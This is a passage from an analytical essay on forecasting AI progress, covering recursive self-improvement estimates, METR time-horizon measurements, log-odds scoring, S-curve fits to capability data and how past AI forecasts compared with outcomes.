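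Another difficulty is that steady progress may depend on ever more effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the industry had to keep hiring to sustain Moore's law.

We can use the growth equation to estimate how much the hiring mattered. Suppose that progress is also proportional to the number of researchers, $L$, so that $dA/dt = cLA^p$. The growth rate is then $cLA^{p-1}$, which stays constant only if $L$ grows $1-p$ times as fast as $A$. The number of transistors doubled every two years, a continuous growth rate of 34.7% a year, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year. The ratio of these rates is 0.19, so $p$ is about 0.81. If the workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, the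 number of transistors would have risen about 1,100-fold in those 43 years instead of 3 million-fold, and its doubling time would have lengthened to nearly eight years by the end.

This contradicts a central assumption of Kurzweil's model, that $p$ is 1. If $p$ is 1, growing resources make progress accelerate, but if it is 0.81, exponentially growing resources only keep progress steady.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

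AI could change this calculation by doing some of the research itself. A better model would then help build the next one, and companies could add researchers by buying computers instead of waiting for a new generation to grow up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how strong this feedback must be for the growth rate to rise without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training compute (the computing power used to train a model). They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

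Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. The measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1.

| Link in the loop | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From research effort to efficiency | 1 | both roughly triple each year |
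| From efficiency to the index | 6.5 | scores of models trained with different amounts of compute |
| From the index to research effort | 0.09 per point | staff at the AI company Anthropic report working four times as fast |

The last estimate is a factor of four over a 16-point rise on the index, or about 9% a point ($\ln 4 / 16 \approx 0.087$). The three links then multiply to 0.56, which is short of the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration by a factor of almost two. Reaching 1 would require about 15% a point.

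Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they add that AI's effect on research has probably been increasing, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

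The result depends heavily on the first link. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort triples, the first link rises to 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, which is enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than before, each unit of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes.

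In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, this would mean that AI had increased research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points. That is plausible, because technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and faster staff speed up research by less than that if experiments still have to wait for computers. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress, but without a sudden explosion. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

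In November 2026, less than six weeks after Naam's post, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

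The study seriously challenges Naam's claim that progress showed no sign of accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post that finds the study convincing, acknowledges that the released models alone could support his view, because the case for a faster trend depends partly on unreleased ones. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. *Iron Makes Iron* reports another objection, that Anthropic's spending on computers is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this, because companies also spend heavily on computers for experiments.

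Staff surveys do little to settle the matter. Anthropic employees told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest model, double what they had said a few months earlier. If a doubling of research effort came from fewer than five points on the index, the loop would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But METR considered the answers very weak evidence, and had criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions in an earlier Anthropic survey (METR, 2026). Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said AI was speeding up its research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

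Even if AI has doubled the pace, the loop may still be below the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that must exceed 1 for improvements to amplify themselves. Suppose each improvement leads to another half as large. The total is then $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots = 2$, so progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that pace. With a reproduction number of 0.56, from Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, progress would become about 2.3 times as fast. A strong loop below the threshold would therefore produce a doubled pace, though a loop that had just passed the threshold could look the same for a while.

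A loop that passes the threshold can also weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts cost the same at first, making one of them ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and making that part infinitely efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of only 2. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. It also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects the opposite because he sees AI research as similar to mathematics, where models went from failing at basic addition to solving famous problems within a few years.

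### From a biased intuition to a forecast

None of these models includes a claim about human intuition. The popular argument is that people think in straight lines, so progress will be faster than they expect. Kurzweil used it against a Nobel laureate who had said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the machines needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but said this would take only 25 calendar years. Those 25 years have passed, and nobody has built such machines.

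The reply assumes that the laureate had imagined a constant rate of progress. He may have already allowed for acceleration, or just meant "not in my lifetime". The argument works best against people who are known to assume that progress will continue at its current rate. Critics of the Human Genome Project made this assumption when they calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the early machines. The project finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule. But the argument doesn't help a forecaster who already uses a growth rate from past data, and he will go wrong if he speeds up his forecast again to correct for a bias he doesn't have.

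The argument also fails if growth slows before the forecast date, as it did for the airspeed record, or if the quantity that compounds is not the one that matters. Kurzweil wrote that computing power was necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. If compute doubles at regular intervals, the index rises in a straight line, and someone who intuitively expects linear progress on the index would be right. A point on the index may still be worth more at higher levels.

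Even when the bias is real, knowing about it doesn't tell a forecaster how much to correct. Suppose someone expects a technology to improve fivefold in twenty years. In the Swiss epidemic experiment, the exponent that described people's errors ranged from 0.39 for the worst-judged question to 1.05 for the best. Correcting the forecast with 0.39 gives a 62-fold improvement, while correcting it with 1.05 gives a 4.6-fold improvement, slightly less than the original guess.

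Amara's law, a popular saying usually credited to the forecaster Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It sounds like a more balanced version of the argument. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that short-term forecasts are too high because they leave out necessary details, and long-term ones are too low because they ignore exponential growth. Drawing a straight line to the right endpoint of an exponential curve would also produce early overestimates.

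But the law does not specify how long the short run lasts, so one can always claim that a disappointing technology has not yet reached its long run. People who look back for examples also tend to remember the technologies that succeeded. In the 1960s airlines ordered supersonic airliners and expected many passengers to fly in them. This expectation was too optimistic for the short run, and it remains too optimistic after sixty years.

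## Measured AI progress: exponential, linear or levelling off

Since 2024, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has doubled about every three months, while their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a nearly straight line. Both measures track the same progress, so whether it counts as exponential depends partly on the unit. One attempt to show that progress was levelling off looked wrong within two weeks. But models do far worse on the AI companies' own research than these measures suggest.

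### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. To measure task lengths, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task six times, and a program checks the results.

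METR next fits a curve relating success to task length. If $h$ is the model's horizon, $t$ the length of a task and $p$ the chance of success, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The left side is the odds of success, and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the odds are even. If $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the odds on an eight-hour task are 1 to 4, a 20% chance. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 30 minutes.

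The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the tasks, so "two hours" is how long a task would take a new hire, not someone who already knows the project.

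### Doubling times and the 16-hour limit

In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

Progress seems to have sped up, but part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, models' time horizons doubled every 109 days since 2024. Switching to the new tasks lowered the measured time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper.

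Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people matter less for the growth rate of AI time horizons than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blog post with mostly AI-written code, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affected only long tasks would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people.

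Estimates of recent models' horizons are especially uncertain because METR needs tasks that a model fails, and few remained by early 2026. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. If all 31 took exactly eight hours and $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 21 of them and one with a 32-hour horizon about 25, a difference that luck could easily produce.

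In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

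METR published updated results in November that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

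### Percentages and log-odds

Most AI tests report a percentage score, which can make steady progress look uneven. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are often a better unit. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success on a task equal $\beta(\ln h - \ln t)$, where $h$ is the model's time horizon and $t$ is the task's length. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds for every task, whether the model's success rate starts at 2% or 60%.

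| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

On a log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as a rise from 10% to 12%.

If a model's log-odds on some test rise by 0.75 a year from a score of 2%, its scores over the next nine years will be 4, 8, 16, 29, 46, 65, 80, 89 and 95%. Someone who watched only the percentages would see almost nothing for two years, then a rapid rise, then a plateau, even though the log-odds rose by the same amount every year.

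Log-odds are not always the right unit either, because they work best when the questions differ mainly in difficulty. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, even a perfect model scores only about 90%, so log-odds level off too as models improve.

### Exponential in hours, linear in points

Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its index on a similar principle. It rates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, and uses the gap between them to predict the model's score. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

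Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of one hour, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. At Epoch's rate, the index rose by about 14 points in that year. If both trends continued for another year, the index would gain another 14 points and the horizon would multiply by 12 again, to 144 hours. A straight-line forecast would be right for the index but would put the horizon at only 23 hours.

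METR's result can also be described as linear, because the logarithm of the time horizon has risen in roughly a straight line. Hours are more useful than their logarithm to a company deciding how much work to give a model, since completing a 16-hour task replaces twice as much labour as completing an eight-hour one. But the longer task isn't necessarily twice as hard, nor is a model that can do it necessarily twice as capable.

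The same progress hardly shows in a third unit, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI has published this figure for its models as they were before the later training that makes them useful as assistants. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. By Lee's figures, the time horizon grew from four minutes to about six hours between the same two models. Perplexity then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity graph is partly a measurement artefact. If the graph is right, though, nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from later stages of training that perplexity does not measure.

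### What a steady rise costs

Linear growth in the index may require exponential growth in training compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' figure, each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, so gaining 14 points a year takes 3.1 doublings a year. Better algorithms supply about 1.6 of these if efficiency triples each year. The other 1.5 have to come from using more compute, which must nearly triple every year. After ten years, companies would be using about 40,000 times as much compute to gain the same 14 points a year.

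If compute doubled only every two years while algorithms kept improving as before, the index would rise by about 9 points a year instead of 14. Progress would slow by a third without reaching a ceiling. The slowdown would probably be larger in practice, because finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments.

A one-off shift in how companies use their compute can also speed up progress for a while. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without needing more compute overall, but one that already uses half cannot.

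### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that had each been the best of their time. A simple logistic (S-shaped) curve through these models' time horizons was steepest on 6 June 2025, when the best models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so this one levels off at about three and a half hours.

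Their main model multiplies two abilities:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r).$$

Here $b$ is the ability of the basic model, $r$ is what it gains from training to reason step by step, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves over time, and $r$ counts only for models with reasoning training. Ge and colleagues estimated that basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its steepest point in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is a new breakthrough. The forecast resembles Kurzweil's series of S-curves, but Ge and colleagues do not assume, as he does, that another curve always follows.

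| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 27 |
| Two abilities, each an S-curve | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two abilities, each a flexible curve | 512 |
| Two abilities, each exponential | 2,875 |

The simple S-curve has a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for the exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise proportional errors. An error of 5 minutes is 3% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon but about as large as GPT-4's entire horizon, so the S-curve's typical error is low mainly because it fits the newest models well.

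The last row shows that the table is limited as evidence. A model with two exponential abilities can reproduce METR's curve exactly if $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, so it should never fit worse. Its error is eight times as large only because Ge and colleagues fitted it by another method. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, that they had tested the curves on the data used to fit them, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. METR avoids logistic curves because it has seen no slowing, and because small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

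On 20 February, eleven days after the date of the preprint, METR published an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than three times the simple S-curve's ceiling. The new tasks explain part of the gap, but they had raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%. In December, METR had also put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, which was already above the ceiling, though the confidence interval was wide. Opus 4.6 also exceeded the long-run exponential, which would have given less than seven hours.

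The two-ability forecast is harder to score because it doesn't diverge from the exponential until July 2026, and by then the best models were already too capable for METR's old tasks to measure well. METR found in November that some abilities are still improving exponentially, which is evidence against the forecast.

In May, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, listed forecasts that had flattened a trend too soon. The Wharton paper came first, the energy agency's solar projections second, and United Nations projections of birth rates third. The UN projections kept showing the decline in various countries easing, but it continued. The criticism of the Wharton paper's S-curves is fair, though Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves.

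### How long an unexplained trend may last

Alexander then applied Lindy's law to AI. Counting from 2019, the trend had lasted seven years, so it had an even chance of lasting another seven and a 22% chance of ending within two. The answer is very different if the count starts in 2024, when the doubling time shortened.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Even chance of lasting until | Chance of ending within two years |
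|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 years | 2033 | 22% |
| 2024 | 2.4 years | late 2028 | 45% |

These answers are compatible because they concern different trends. If horizons went back to doubling every 196.5 days, the fast trend would be over and the slow one would continue. But over two years, the slow trend multiplies horizons by 13 and the fast one by about 300. The rule can't be used to choose between the trends, so a forecaster has to pick one before applying it.

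Lindy's law also assumes that the forecaster sees the trend at a random point in its lifetime and knows nothing about its causes. Neither is quite true of AI. People tend to notice a trend when it is striking, and they know that companies cannot triple their compute forever. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better, and asks anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level either to model the causes or to explain why the law does not apply.

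### Benchmarks and the companies' own research

All these trends come from tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (November 2026) compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) do the companies' own work. He converted scores on Epoch's index into time horizons on METR's scale. For the same models at 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

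For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. These larger ratios are less reliable, because 26.7 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its own measurements.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often agents complete research assignments without human help.

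| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

METR's formula gives a rough horizon from these figures if we treat the assignments as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoint of each range. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, because success falls less sharply with task length in October than in March. Naam's short, slowly growing horizon therefore looks right at 80%, though this estimate extrapolates to much shorter tasks than OpenAI's table covers. At 50%, the horizon grows rapidly, but from a much lower level than in METR's tests.

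Naam lists three objections to his comparison. First, Epoch's index may be the wrong measure to convert. Second, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. This could affect the comparison with September's best model, but it can't explain the factor of 33, which compares the same models. Third, some real assignments may be impossible. If a quarter of OpenAI's were impossible, no agent could reach 80% overall. Leaving those out would raise the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about an hour, which explains only a factor of four.

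OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate understates the improvement. Success also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of work on research infrastructure.

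METR expected a gap between its tests and real work. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. It has found that agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Part of the gap may also come from the human completion times used to measure task length. A newcomer takes longer than an employee who knows the project, so the same task can count as longer in METR's tests than in a company's records.

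Other evidence supports Naam's main point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America suggests this is because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer.

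A forecaster most needs to know whether this gap is growing. If AI's performance on real work always lagged behind its test results by a factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, which is about 15 months at the rate since 2024 or 2.7 years at the rate since 2019. The test results would then be ahead by a fixed time, but they would still show how fast AI was improving at real work. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay grow. However, his evidence on OpenAI's growth covers only June to October, and the assignments may have become harder during those months.

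## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Most recent forecasts of AI progress were too low, especially for mathematics and company revenue. Many forecasters correctly multiplied by a growth rate but chose one that was too low, so exponential growth bias, the popular explanation, fits the errors poorly. Over the same years, progress on driverless cars was far slower than forecast, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on the economy so far.

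### An experiment on the bias and AI

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner tested whether exponential growth bias affects people's views of AI. From two experiments with several hundred Americans, they concluded that the bias leads people to underestimate AI, and that people reject unwelcome consequences of fast progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves.

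The University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times and becomes more than 184 billion dollars. The correct sum is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. Someone probably did the doubling correctly and then wrote "billion" for "quadrillion", a mistake about large numbers rather than compounding.

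Meikle had already tested the same ideas in six online studies for his 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*. In one, 455 people guessed how much a dollar would grow to at various annual rates. At 10% a year, 61% guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 50% a year, 98% guessed too low for year 20 and 100% for year 40. The typical guess for 20 years of 50% growth was about $40, but the correct answer is $3,325.

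In another study, with 802 people, participants estimated the growth rate themselves. They said how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving each year. They then saw what their answers implied after 50 years. Someone who had said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

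| Participants | Agreement, humans | Agreement, chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| Those who chose growth of 50% a year or more | 4.31 | 4.89 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed less with the result of their own assumptions when the computers overtook humans, which suggests some wishful thinking. But the difference was small, and even in the human version people agreed slightly more than they disagreed, so "reject" is too strong. A participant could also, without contradiction, believe that computers now improve by 50% a year and doubt that they will do so for 50 years.

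The dissertation's evidence that the bias makes people underestimate AI is weaker. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various tasks. Most gave future dates for four tasks that computers had already done. For example, the median date for identifying types of cancer in patients was 2030, but Meikle dated this achievement to 2016. Someone who hadn't heard about the achievement would give the same answer without misjudging compound growth. A different group answered the question about the growing dollar, so the studies can't show that people with a stronger bias expected less of AI.

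The ordinary people in Meikle's study expected faster progress than experts did, contrary to another of his predictions. They saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, while experts in an earlier survey had said 2045. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, the participants' date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040.

### Forecasts scored against outcomes

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI test scores. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the outcome was 50.3%. They also guessed too low on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, expecting 57.1% when the outcome was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on recognising images altered to fool the model.

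AI researchers have also underestimated progress in mathematics. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a December 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had published in leading venues. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians may need several years to check the proof, but if it holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

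The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. They expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no consistent model in mind. The forecast for every task also moved 12 years earlier in a single year, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. Portfolio adds that only about a tenth of those invited replied, and that the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies.

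Other forecasts are precise enough to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the predictions of 421 people surveyed by AI Digest around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually confident of fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting political events) and members of the public. Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored his own forecasts alongside the others.

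| What they forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most of the panel | 3 hours | reached in April |
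| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Todd | 6 hours | apparently on track |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | AI 2027 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

All the revenue figures are annualised, meaning recent income is scaled up to a full year. The AI Digest survey forecasts are medians. The 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is Todd's figure. The institute's own figure is 33%, which still beats his forecast a year early.

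Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panel member did worse. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He also reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

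In the FrontierMath rows, the error depended on who was forecasting. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Months later, Todd expected only 32% a year after that, and most of the panel expected less than he did. The survey respondents believed in faster progress, but they were not obviously better at arithmetic.

The table's nine rows also provide only about as much evidence as two or three independent forecasts would, because the same few models produce all these test scores and most of the revenue. One unexpectedly good year therefore makes every forecast too low at once.

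Forecasts can also be hard to score when they are about people's later opinions rather than events. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that its experts gave a 23% probability to rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after a critic objected. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress most resembled the rapid scenario.

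### Forecasts that ran too fast

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but more than sixty years later they still cannot.

Driverless cars don't fit well with the theory that ordinary people underestimate technology. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when driverless cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. Meikle presented the gap as a sign that the public would be surprised by how soon the cars arrived. In 2026 driverless cars drive far less than 1% of American miles, so the public's guess looks better than Russell's.

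AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five forecasts it has settled. It includes Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme, so its score is weak evidence about ordinary forecasts. Todd suggests a milder correction for forecasts by company leaders, whose six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

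*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might advance over the following years, gave a revenue figure for September 2026 that was much too low. But Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario places two years after publication would take between 27 and 34 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues had said that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI but that their median dates were later, so events slower than the scenario don't necessarily contradict their full forecast.

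During 2025, the typical forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved later. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?*, from 80,000 Hours, explains why enthusiasm faded that year. People in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, would also make them better at messier work, but it became clear during the year that this mostly wasn't happening. The new dates may prove too late, but nobody can tell yet.

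Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share was about 0.6%.

Longer-range forecasts of economic growth remain modest. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, describes a 2026 study in which economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public considered several scenarios up to 2030. They expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that economists have mostly doubted that AI is causing rising graduate unemployment, though they now take future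 disruption more seriously.

Not all earlier forecasts of AI's abilities were too slow. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

### What pattern of errors each explanation predicts

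Low forecasts alone do not reveal their cause, because several mistakes would produce them. The explanations differ in where they predict errors.

| Explanation | Forecasts too low for | Forecasts too high for |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | anything that keeps compounding, especially if it is fast or the forecast is long | – |
| A change of trend in 2024 | whatever sped up, until forecasters adopt the new rate | whatever returned to the old rate |
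| Deliberate caution | whatever keeps growing fast | whatever stalls |
| Misread percentages | test scores that start low | test scores that are already high |
| Wishful thinking | unwelcome developments | welcome developments |
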